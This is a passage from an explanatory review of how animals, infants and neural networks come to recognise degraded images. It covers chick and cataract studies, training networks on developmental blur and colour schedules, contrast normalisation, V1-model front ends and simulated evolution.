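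These experiments tested changes of viewpoint, but two others come closer to testing degraded images. *Mom's shadow* showed newly hatched chicks two-dimensional displays of random dots in which a solid shape appeared only when the dots moved. The chicks recognised familiar shapes in the moving displays, without any outline, texture or shading. The motion supplied information that a degraded still photograph lacks, so the result may not apply to noisy images.

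In the other experiment, Regolin and Vallortigara (1995) raised chicks with a triangle that was partly covered by a bar. When the chicks later had a choice, they preferred a whole triangle to one with the covered part missing, although they had never seen a whole one. Vallortigara (2006) points out in *The Cognitive Chicken* that animals constantly deal with incomplete views, because most objects around them are opaque and overlap. If hiding part of an object counts as degradation, these chicks could deal with it after very little experience, which favours inherited structure, at least for this kind of degradation in this species.

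### Starting with sharp vision

A newborn baby's acuity is about 20/400, meaning that the baby must be 20 feet away to see what an adult with good sight sees from 400. Acuity reaches nearly adult levels within about a year. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, propose that this early blur is useful. A child who sees only coarse patterns has to combine information over large areas, and may continue to do so after fine detail becomes visible.

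*Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear images* (Jang and Tong, 2021) takes its evidence from people from research on children treated for cataracts present at birth. It reports that patients who had surgery at 2 to 12 months of age could still distinguish individual facial features years later, but were severely impaired at noticing changes in how the features were arranged. They also had trouble seeing the overall form of patterns made of dots.

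The usual explanation is a critical period, an early stage when the brain must see faces to process them normally later. Vogelsang and colleagues suggest instead that these children missed the blurry stage, because their eyes had matured behind the cataract and gave them unusually sharp vision from the start. This is more plausible for a child treated at four years than for one treated at two months, whose immature retina would still blur images somewhat.

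Vogelsang and colleagues tested the idea by training a version of AlexNet to recognise faces. One network saw blurred faces for 250 passes through the training images and then clear ones for another 250, like a normal infant. A second saw clear faces throughout, like a child treated for cataracts. Others saw only blurred faces, or clear ones followed by blurred ones. The network that went from blurred to clear faces did best overall on test faces with varying amounts of blur. Its first-layer filters also covered larger areas of the image. This makes sense because neighbouring pixels in a blurred picture are almost identical, so a small filter detects little difference between them.

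Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, replicated the result but disputed the conclusion. On clear faces, the network trained first on blurred faces did worse than the one trained only on clear faces. Its advantage came from the blurred test pictures, which resembled part of its training set. Katzhendler and Weinshall therefore trained another network on a mix of blurred and clear faces from the start, and it outperformed the blur-first network at every level of blur.

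They then trained one network on blurred pictures for 250 passes before giving it and a second network the same 500 passes through mixed pictures. The network with the extra training did worse. Starting with blurred pictures also didn't help when the researchers shrank the pictures to imitate distant faces. Finally, they reused the networks' learned features to recognise new faces, indoor scenes and flowers. Features learned from clear pictures generally worked better, even though their filters were smaller.

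The critique shows that training on blurred images helped these networks, but seeing those images first did not. That fits the augmentation experiments, in which networks mostly became robust to what they had trained on. The critique does not entirely refute the developmental idea. A network can change as easily late in training as at the beginning, but a child's brain is more adaptable early in life, so early habits might last longer. An infant also can't get a mixture of sharp and blurred images while its eyes are immature, so starting with blur may be the best that biology allows.

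Jang and Tong tested whether the benefit extends from faces to objects. They trained one AlexNet on 395 celebrities' faces and another on the 1,000 ImageNet categories, reducing the blur in five stages until the pictures were clear. Because they had fewer photographs of each person than of each category, they made 100 passes at each stage for faces and 10 for objects, so each network processed roughly 12,000 pictures per person or category at each level of blur.

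The face network was still robust to blur at the end of training, but the object network shifted towards fine detail as the training images became clearer, and could no longer handle the blur it had trained on. The same happened with networks trained to distinguish breeds of dog, kinds of bird, or animate from inanimate things. A face can be identified from its coarse structure, whereas fine detail seems more useful for telling many kinds of object apart.

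Jang and Tong conclude that blurry vision in infancy is "insufficient" to explain why adults recognise blurred objects. If practice is the explanation, people probably need to keep practising after infancy, which everyday defocus and peripheral vision let them do. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) suggest in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* that early blur may make categories easier to learn, but this is different from recognising them in blurred pictures. Other researchers have since used the cataract findings to design longer developmental schedules.

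The US National Eye Institute, which funded the 2018 study, suggested that children might benefit if their acuity improved more gradually after cataract surgery. This suggestion is a weak basis for treatment because researchers disagree about the neural network results.

### Starting with full colour

Newborns also see colour poorly, because their cones are immature. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, tested ten children who were born blind and gained sight late. The children had received surgery through Project Prakash, an Indian programme that treats blind children and studies how their vision develops. Several months or years after surgery, they recognised markedly fewer objects in greyscale pictures than in colour ones. Normally sighted children of the same ages showed no such drop.

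The researchers' explanation resembles the one for blur. A normal infant first learns to recognise things mainly by differences in brightness and learns to use colour later. The late-sighted children had mature cones when they first saw, so they may have come to rely too much on colour.

MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color* describes how researchers tested this by training AlexNet in several ways. A network trained on grey pictures first and coloured ones later could recognise both, and it also coped with altered hues. One trained only on colour did poorly on grey or recoloured pictures. A third, trained on colour first and grey later, was less accurate on grey pictures than the grey-first network. Here the order seems to matter, unlike in Katzhendler and Weinshall's experiments with blur. The grey-first network kept its early strategy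 after colour was introduced, because that strategy already worked.

The evidence from the children is less secure. Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, point out that some of the normally sighted children got nearly everything right, so their scores had little room to change. Suppose, for example, that removing colour lowers the late-sighted children from 60% to 50% correct and the normally sighted children from 97% to 95.5%. The late-sighted children lose 10 percentage points and the others lose 1.5, and relative robustness is 0.83 for the late-sighted children and 0.98 for the others, so the late-sighted children seem to depend much more on colour. But the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of about 1.5 in both groups, so by that measure colour matters about equally to both.

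When Wallis and Martin reanalysed the real data on the odds scale, they found no sign that the effect of colour differed between the groups. Depending on their starting assumptions, the data were about 3 to 33 times as probable under a model without this difference as under one with it. This does not prove the original analysis wrong. Henrik Singmann, who refereed their paper, argued that their model was not necessarily better than the original test, and that the choice depends on which assumptions one finds more believable. Wallis and Martin agreed that the conclusion depends on the choice of model.

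Wallis and Martin noted another difficulty in the first version of their paper. Children in both groups saw the pictures in grey before seeing them in colour, so they might have done better the second time through familiarity. But children who already scored near 100% on the grey pictures could not improve much.

Poor acuity could also make colour more useful. Children who have cataract surgery several years after birth often have lasting losses of acuity and contrast sensitivity. *Color Vision Under Blur* reports that colour made no difference when people viewed sharp scenes but helped modestly when the scenes were heavily blurred. Late-sighted children might therefore rely on colour because their acuity is poor now, regardless of how well they saw when they first gained sight. A fair comparison would need normally sighted children viewing pictures blurred to match the patients' acuity.

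Even if the original explanation is right, robustness would not come from experience alone, because the immature retina that keeps a newborn from seeing colour is inherited.

### Removing a degradation without depriving the eye

These studies have limits as evidence about people. Chickens kept their assumption about light even when their surroundings were completely reversed, while human adults changed theirs after training. Colour vision may also differ, since experiments on chicks raised in light of one colour suggest that they have an innate basis for ordering hues. The samples are also small. Sugita compared four deprived monkeys with four controls. Even if every deprived monkey had done worse than every control, there would be a 1 in 70 probability of that result by chance. That would be fairly convincing evidence of an effect, but eight animals are too few to measure its size.

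Years without patterned vision can permanently impair the visual system, so a child whose cataracts were treated late may do badly on a test because of this damage rather than a lack of practice with that kind of image. Successes are easier to interpret, because an animal that recognises something despite abnormal rearing did not need the normal experience it missed.

The experiments tested colour, shading, viewpoint, hidden parts, faces and greyscale pictures. The largest gap is that none of them raised animals without noise, blur, fog or dim light and then tested them on the degradation they had missed, so the experiments do not show whether an animal needs to have seen fog to see well in it.

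Wood's chambers could be adapted to test whether robustness to noise depends on practice with it. One group of chicks would see an object only in clear, bright pictures, and another would see it both clear and covered in noise. Both groups would then choose between that object and a new one, in clear and in noisy pictures. Guessing would give a score of 50%, so a chick that scored 80% on clear pictures and 65% on noisy ones would be 30 and 15 points above chance, a relative robustness of 15/30, or 0.5. If the two groups had similar values, robustness would not depend on practice.

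Some natural degradation would remain, because even bright light contains a little photon noise and a chick's vision is blurred away from the centre of gaze. But the chicks in the clear group would get better images than usual, so the experiment should avoid the damage caused by darkness or cataracts. If Vogelsang and colleagues are right, however, unusually good images early in life could also do harm. The researchers would have to test the chicks on other visual tasks too, to distinguish a specific weakness at seeing in noise from a general change in how they see.

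## Networks given infant-like input or built-in visual processing

Researchers can test what early blur contributes to vision by training a neural network without it, an experiment they can't run on babies. They can filter the network's training images to match what infants see at each age, leave out part of the filter, or put the ages in the wrong order. They can also build a stage of adult visual processing into a network and train it on clean photographs.

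### A schedule from birth to age 25

The most detailed imitation of visual development is the *developmental visual diet*, a training method from a team led by Tim Kietzmann at the University of Osnabrück. Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil* (2026) reports that the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The team collected measurements of human vision from birth to 25 years and fitted smooth curves to them. During training, a program uses these curves to alter every picture to match the acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision of the network's current "age".

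For acuity, the program blurs the picture with a Gaussian filter whose width in pixels is

σ = 4 × (20/600) × *w* / (100 × *x*),

where *w* is the width of the picture and *x* is acuity written as a fraction. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a newborn's acuity of about 20/400 gives a σ of 6 pixels. At 20/100 it is 1.5 pixels, and at 20/20 only 0.3.

Contrast sensitivity is the ability to detect faint differences between light and dark. To imitate its growth, the program splits each picture into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

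*T<sub>t</sub>* = *P*<sub>max</sub> β (1 − *C<sub>t</sub>*) / max(*t*/λ, 1).

Here *P*<sub>max</sub> is the power of the strongest pattern, and *C<sub>t</sub>* is contrast sensitivity at age *t* in months, on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how high the threshold starts and how quickly it falls. If β is 0.0001 and *C* is 0 at birth, the newborn network loses every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. The threshold halves when *C* reaches 0.5, provided *t* is still below λ, and disappears when *C* reaches 1.

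Blur removes fine patterns, even those with high contrast. The contrast threshold removes low-contrast patterns of any size, such as faint mottling on an animal's coat, but keeps bold outlines.

For colour, the program mixes the picture with its greyscale version:

*I<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − *S<sub>t</sub>*) *I*<sub>grey</sub> + *S<sub>t</sub>* *I*<sub>colour</sub>,

where *S<sub>t</sub>* rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. A reddish pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 50 and 50 has a grey value of about 95. With *S* at 0.4, it becomes a dull 137, 77 and 77.

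The networks made 300 passes through their training pictures. Kietzmann's team concentrated on three versions of the schedule:

| Version | Months of development per pass | Passes to reach age 25 | β | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD-S | 1 | 300 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| DVD-B | 2 | 150 | 0.0001 | 150 |
| DVD-P | 4 | 75 | 0.0004 | 50 |

The team chose these settings by trying 48 combinations on a small picture collection and looking at the balance between accuracy and shape bias. It then used the chosen settings on larger collections without further tuning. The networks' strong shape bias is therefore partly a result of this selection. This is less of a worry for robustness to degraded images, because the team did not choose the settings to improve it. Measurements of infants don't determine the settings either, since no experiment can establish how many months of childhood one pass through a collection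 represents. The team doesn't claim that a pass matches an infant's waking time.

### Shape bias and accuracy on degraded images

The main tests used ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 0.34, while the three developmental versions scored between 0.70 and 0.90. The top of that range is close to the 0.88 measured in the youngest children in the Bern experiments.

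However, settings that strengthened shape bias tended to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Infobae reports that the method allows smaller networks to train on less data without losing accuracy, which seems too favourable given this trade-off. The method adds little training time because it only alters the training pictures, and the finished network runs as fast as any other of the same design.

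Kietzmann's team also tested networks on pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a market, whose layout hides the outline of a teapot, sailboat or other object. Networks trained on restyled photographs recognised few of the hidden shapes, despite their strong shape bias. The developmental networks did better than these and several much larger models, including GPT-4o.

The team then tested the networks on 16 degradations, each at five strengths. These were four kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (rain, drizzle, snow and an icy window) and four losses of image quality, such as JPEG compression and missing pixels. At high strengths, the developmental network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on low-quality images. These multiples don't show how much of the gap to people remains, because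 a doubling could be a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

The team compared networks with people only for Gaussian blur, using results from 20 observers. The developmental network's accuracy fell at roughly the same rate as the observers', for both objects and faces. But the network had trained on Gaussian blur, which the schedule uses to imitate poor acuity.

The result for noise is more informative, because the schedule adds no noise to the pictures. The improvement probably occurs because random pixel noise has the same average power at every scale, whereas in ordinary photographs broad patterns are much stronger than fine ones. As a rough rule, a photograph's power falls with the square of the number of cycles across it. If the picture is 100 times as strong as the noise at 2 cycles, the two are equal at 20, and the noise is four times as strong at 40. A network that has learned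 to use broad patterns therefore relies on the part of the picture that noise affects least.

All the networks in this comparison, including the ordinary one, were trained with the same routine augmentation, which included blur, changes of brightness and conversion to grey. The developmental network's advantage must therefore come from something beyond occasional exposure to blur, such as how heavily its training images were degraded or when.

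The 16 degradations did not include fog or low contrast. Testing these would have been useful, because Jang and Tong's blur-trained networks failed on both, and a training schedule that imitates weak contrast sensitivity might help with them.

### Contrast sensitivity and the order of training

Kietzmann's team trained networks on every combination of the schedule's three parts, acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour, to separate their effects. Contrast sensitivity alone gave about as strong a shape bias as the full schedule. It was also the largest contributor to robustness on most degradations. Acuity or colour alone helped with motion blur, defocus and JPEG compression but did little for noise or bad weather. All three together gave the greatest robustness overall.

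The small effect of acuity on robustness to noise seems to conflict with Jang and Tong's finding that training on strong blur greatly improves it. The results may differ because of how long the blur lasted. Jang and Tong kept four-fifths of the pictures blurred throughout training, whereas in the developmental schedule most of the blur disappears during the first year of life, which takes up only 6 of the 300 passes in DVD-B. Jang and Tong also found that a network trained to recognise objects lost its robustness to blur when the pictures gradually became clear.

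Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so its filter affects many more of the training pictures. Kietzmann's team suggests that this longer period of immaturity may have a more lasting effect on how a viewer perceives shape. If so, the advantage of contrast sensitivity could come partly from longer exposure, not only from the kind of filter. Applying each filter for the same number of training passes would separate the two effects.

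The team also tested whether order matters by training a network on the same simulated ages in random order. From the stage of training equivalent to about 20 months, the network trained in chronological order kept a stronger shape bias than the shuffled one. This supports a benefit from starting with poor vision, which Katzhendler and Weinshall did not find when they mixed blurred and clear faces. But they measured accuracy on faces. The shuffled-order comparison measured choices between shape and texture, so it does not establish that chronological order makes a network more accurate in noise or snow.

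The comparison of acuity, contrast and colour used only one training run for each network, as did the degradation tests of DVD-S and DVD-P. Networks trained from different random starting parameters end up slightly different, so one run can reveal a large effect but is not enough to rank networks that perform similarly. The team made three runs for the main comparison on 16 degradations and for the shuffled-order test, so those results are more reliable.

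### Other imitations of infant experience

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), a separate group, found similar benefits when training networks without labels. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, they trained networks on videos of objects and imitated three features of infancy: colour that developed gradually, blur that gave way to sharp images, and scenes that changed smoothly over short periods. Each feature made the networks more robust to corruptions, as did all three together.

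Colour and acuity therefore seem more useful in these experiments than in those of Kietzmann's team. The networks learned from video instead of labelled photographs, which could explain the disagreement. Cai and colleagues did not imitate contrast sensitivity, so their experiments cannot show whether it would have had a larger effect than the other features.

Infant-like input may also produce some of the visual system's internal organisation. Primates have a magnocellular pathway, which responds quickly and handles coarse patterns, and a parvocellular pathway, which handles fine detail and colour. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports that networks trained on a sequence of images that mimics visual development had internal responses closer to those measured in brains and relied more on overall shape. The division between the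 two pathways looks inherited, but it could depend partly on the order in which visual abilities mature.

Besides filtering images, researchers can make a network's experience more childlike by training it on video recorded from a child's viewpoint. Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on 200 hours of video from a camera worn by one child. The video shows what was in front of the child, including repeated views of the same household objects, but not the blur and weak colour of an infant's vision. Huber and colleagues estimate that 200 hours is only 0.7% of the time a five-year-old has been awake. Kietzmann's team proposes combining such video with its own filters.

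Moving around may teach a learner to use shape. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on the views of a simulated animal moving through its surroundings. The networks first distinguished objects by colour and later by shape. By varying the rearing conditions, the researchers found that seeing many views of the same object caused the change. They also list biologically plausible sensors among the requirements for shape perception. Shape perception can therefore depend on varied views as well as early blur, and infants normally experience both.

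### An inherited timetable for experience

The developmental networks became more robust because they trained on degraded images, which fits the practice explanation. In people, however, the immature eye and brain degrade the images, and both mature on a largely inherited timetable, so every baby with normal eyes sees blurred, low-contrast images first, wherever it grows up. If these experiments are a good guide to infants, evolution contributes to robustness by shaping the images that the young visual system practises on.

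In the two-by-two design, this would be an interaction between inheritance and experience. The shuffled network received the same filtered images without the timetable, so its weaker shape bias roughly measures what the timetable adds. The disputed research on children treated for cataracts also suggests that the timetable matters.

The analogy is weaker for the brain than for the eye. Measurements of an infant's acuity and contrast sensitivity reflect the limits of both, but the filter applies all of these limits before the image reaches the network. An immature brain may receive information that it cannot yet use, whereas the network never receives that information.

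In *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks* (Mohapatra, 2026), a small network learned over a simulated first year from input filtered to imitate an infant's immature senses. At the newborn stage, a toy's position could not be predicted from the network's activity (*R*² = 0.00, where *R*² is the share of variation in position that could be predicted). A network trained directly to find the toy in the same filtered images reached 0.57, so the images contained information that the first network had not yet learned to extract. Attributing all of an infant's poor performance to bad images would therefore exaggerate how bad those images are.

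How quickly an infant's acuity improves may also depend on what the infant sees. Children who go without patterned vision for years often have lasting losses of acuity, so normal maturation requires some visual experience. In the network experiments, by contrast, the images sharpen on a fixed schedule whether or not the network learns anything.

### Contrast normalisation

Building part of the visual system into a network tests inheritance more directly, because the training pictures can stay clean. One candidate is *contrast normalisation*, a common model of the contrast gain control that Geirhos and colleagues mention. Each unit divides its own input by the activity of a group of units around it:

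*R<sub>i</sub>* = *D<sub>i</sub>*² / (σ² + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *D<sub>j</sub>*²).

*D<sub>i</sub>* is the unit's drive, meaning how well the picture matches the pattern the unit prefers. The sum covers all the units in the group, including unit *i*, and σ is a constant that keeps the response small when there is almost nothing to see. (It is not the width of a blur, which has the same symbol.)

Suppose four units have drives of 40, 20, 10 and 10, and σ is 5. The first unit's response is 1,600/(25 + 2,200), or 0.72. When fog cuts the drives to 30% of these values, or 12, 6, 3 and 3, the response is 144/(25 + 198), or 0.65. Without the division, the squared drive would fall from 1,600 to 144, a loss of 91%. Normalisation reduces the loss to about 10%, so later stages of vision get nearly the same signal in fog as in clear air.

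Now suppose the contrast is normal but each unit's drive includes random noise with an average square of 400. The average squared drive rises to 2,000 for the first unit and 500 for the weakest. The table uses these averages to approximate the responses.

| Condition | Response of strongest unit | Response of weakest units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full contrast | 0.72 | 0.045 | 16 |
| 30% contrast | 0.65 | 0.040 | 16 |
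| 5% contrast | 0.13 | 0.008 | 16 |
| Full contrast with noise | 0.52 | 0.13 | 4 |

Lower contrast leaves the ratio between the units at 16, although at 5% contrast the constant σ dominates and the responses become very weak. Noise reduces the ratio to 4. Normalisation cannot restore the ratio, because it divides every unit's squared drive by the same number. In fog and noise together, the averages would be 544 and 409, a ratio of 1.3.

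Normalisation may still help a little with noise by keeping the total activity within the range that later layers received in training. It would not separate the activity produced by the object from the activity produced by the noise.

A network with contrast normalisation, which adjusts to the contrast of each picture, would have a built-in advantage in fog. Batch normalisation, used in networks such as ResNet-50, does not make this adjustment. After training, it divides by averages stored from the training pictures, whatever the contrast of the photograph being processed.

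### A fixed model of the primary visual cortex

A more ambitious approach is to copy a whole stage of the visual system. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes. In 2020, Dapello and colleagues introduced VOneNet, which puts a fixed model of V1 in front of an otherwise ordinary convolutional network. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes how this front end works:

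1. A bank of Gabor filters scans the picture. Each filter responds to stripes of a particular width and tilt within a small area. The designers drew these widths, tilts and areas at random from the ranges that experimenters have observed in real neurons.
2. Half of the 512 channels imitate *simple cells*, which respond to a pattern in a precise position. The other half imitate *complex cells*, which tolerate small shifts.
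3. The model adds random variation to the responses, as neurons do. Like the variation in photon counts, it is roughly Poisson.

Training adjusts the rest of the network but not the filters. A complex cell can tolerate shifts by combining two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If their outputs are 0.8 and 0.6, the combined strength is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. A small shift might change the outputs to 0.6 and 0.8, but the strength would still be 1.

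According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), the V1 model greatly improved resistance to adversarial attacks, which are designed to fool a particular network. For ordinary degradations, the benefit depended on which filters the model included. Removing the filters for the finest stripes made the network more robust to blur but less resistant to attacks by someone with full knowledge of the network.

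A network without filters for fine stripes loses little when a picture is blurred, because blur weakens fine stripes much more than coarse ones. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of *s* pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every *L* pixels by exp(−2π²*s*²/*L*²). When *s* is 2, stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep 93% of their contrast, while those that repeat every 4 pixels keep less than 1%, so filters for fine stripes contribute almost nothing useful. However, the network has less detail to work with in sharp pictures.

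Later researchers combined several V1 models, each designed to handle a particular attack or corruption, which suggests that no single set of filters was best for all of them. The brain faces the same conflict between coarse and fine detail, but it can keep many kinds of filter and rely on different ones in different conditions.

The details of the filters also seem to matter. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) tested networks with V1-like front ends on small photographs altered by the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. It concludes that a front end makes a network more robust only if it represents images as real V1 neurons do. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* reports a further improvement from modelling the processing before signals reach the cortex.

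These results are some evidence for inherited structure, since a front end that training cannot change can improve robustness. But the designers took the filter settings for their copy of V1 from measurements of neurons, presumably in animals that had grown up with normal vision. Those animals might have acquired some of the copied properties by seeing, so copying V1 does not fully separate inheritance from experience.

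When the model's random variation is active during training, the rest of the network has to recognise objects from noisy signals even though the photographs are clean, so it gets practice with noise, much like a network trained on noisy pictures. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision* removed the variation from its models for small images, which is the sort of comparison needed to separate the effect of the filters from that of practice with noise.

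The survey also describes networks trained to classify photographs and predict recordings from a macaque's V1 at the same time. These networks relied more on the important parts of a picture and less on noise. As with the fixed filters, the recordings can transfer to the network whatever the monkey had inherited or learned.

### Structure before the first image

Networks can also help show what a visual system might have before it receives any images. SciTechDaily's *Johns Hopkins Study Challenges Billion-Dollar AI Models* describes 2025 research in which Mick Bonner and colleagues compared dozens of untrained networks with brain activity in people and other primates. Adding units to convolutional networks made their responses more brain-like, until they rivalled those of conventionally trained systems. Similar changes to transformers and fully connected networks had little effect.

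Bonner suggests that evolution may have arrived at a similar design for good reason. The result shows how much a simple design can contribute without learning, which fits Zador's argument that a small genome has to rely on general rules. But the result concerns resemblance to brain activity. Standard convolutional networks have the same kind of design and still recognise noisy images badly, so the basic design alone is not enough for robustness.

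Before a young mammal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity pass across the retina. Neighbouring cells tend to fire in the same wave, which gives the brain information about which cells are close together. Suppose a connection grows by a fixed amount each time the cells at both ends are active. If neighbours fire together in 8 waves out of 10 and distant cells in 2, connections between neighbours grow four times as fast. The brain can then build an orderly map without seeing anything and without genes that specify each connection.

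This is learning from activity, but it belongs with inherited structure because it comes before visual experience. Artificial networks can also benefit from training before they see meaningful data. *Target noise* (2026) first trained networks to reproduce random noise and then gave them their real task. These networks learned considerably faster than networks that started from random parameters, and their early training was more stable. The method didn't require extra pictures or changes to the network's design.

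The comparison with the retina is loose because retinal waves, unlike independent random noise, contain information about which cells are neighbours. Faster learning is also different from greater robustness. Researchers could use the genome-compressed networks of Shuvaev and colleagues to test inherited robustness more directly. They could compress one set of classifiers trained on clean pictures and another trained on foggy ones, rebuild both, and test them on fog before any further training. If the networks rebuilt from the fog-trained classifiers did better, they would have inherited some robustness through the simulated genome.

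### Simulated evolution

Unlike genome compression, a simulation of natural selection doesn't have to pass on what a parent learned. It creates a population of virtual animals whose genes specify features such as pupil size, receptor spacing and wiring rules. Each animal performs a task, perhaps after some learning. The simulation then copies the genes of the most successful animals with small random changes, discards what they learned, and repeats the process for many generations.

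Such a simulation could show how natural tuning might work. In an animal with a simple pinhole eye, doubling the pupil's diameter lets in four times as much light, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio of the photon counts. But it also spreads each point of light into a patch twice as wide. Animals that search for food at dusk should therefore evolve wider pupils than those that search at noon, as long as the food is large enough to recognise despite the extra blur.

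A simulation of this kind can show that selection could produce a certain form of robustness and how that form depends on the environment, but not that selection produced it in our ancestors. The programmer decides what the genes can change, how the animals learn and which failures are fatal. If fog is the main cause of death in the simulated world, resistance to fog will probably evolve, but we would still not know how often fog determined whether real animals survived.

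The programmer also chooses the number of generations and how much each individual learns in its lifetime. When there are many generations of very short lives, most of the robustness has to evolve, but individuals that live long and see plenty of degraded images can learn it, which weakens selection for inborn robustness. A simulation would be better evidence about real evolution if it balanced evolution and learning realistically and correctly predicted differences between living species, such as those between the eyes of related animals that are active by day and by night.
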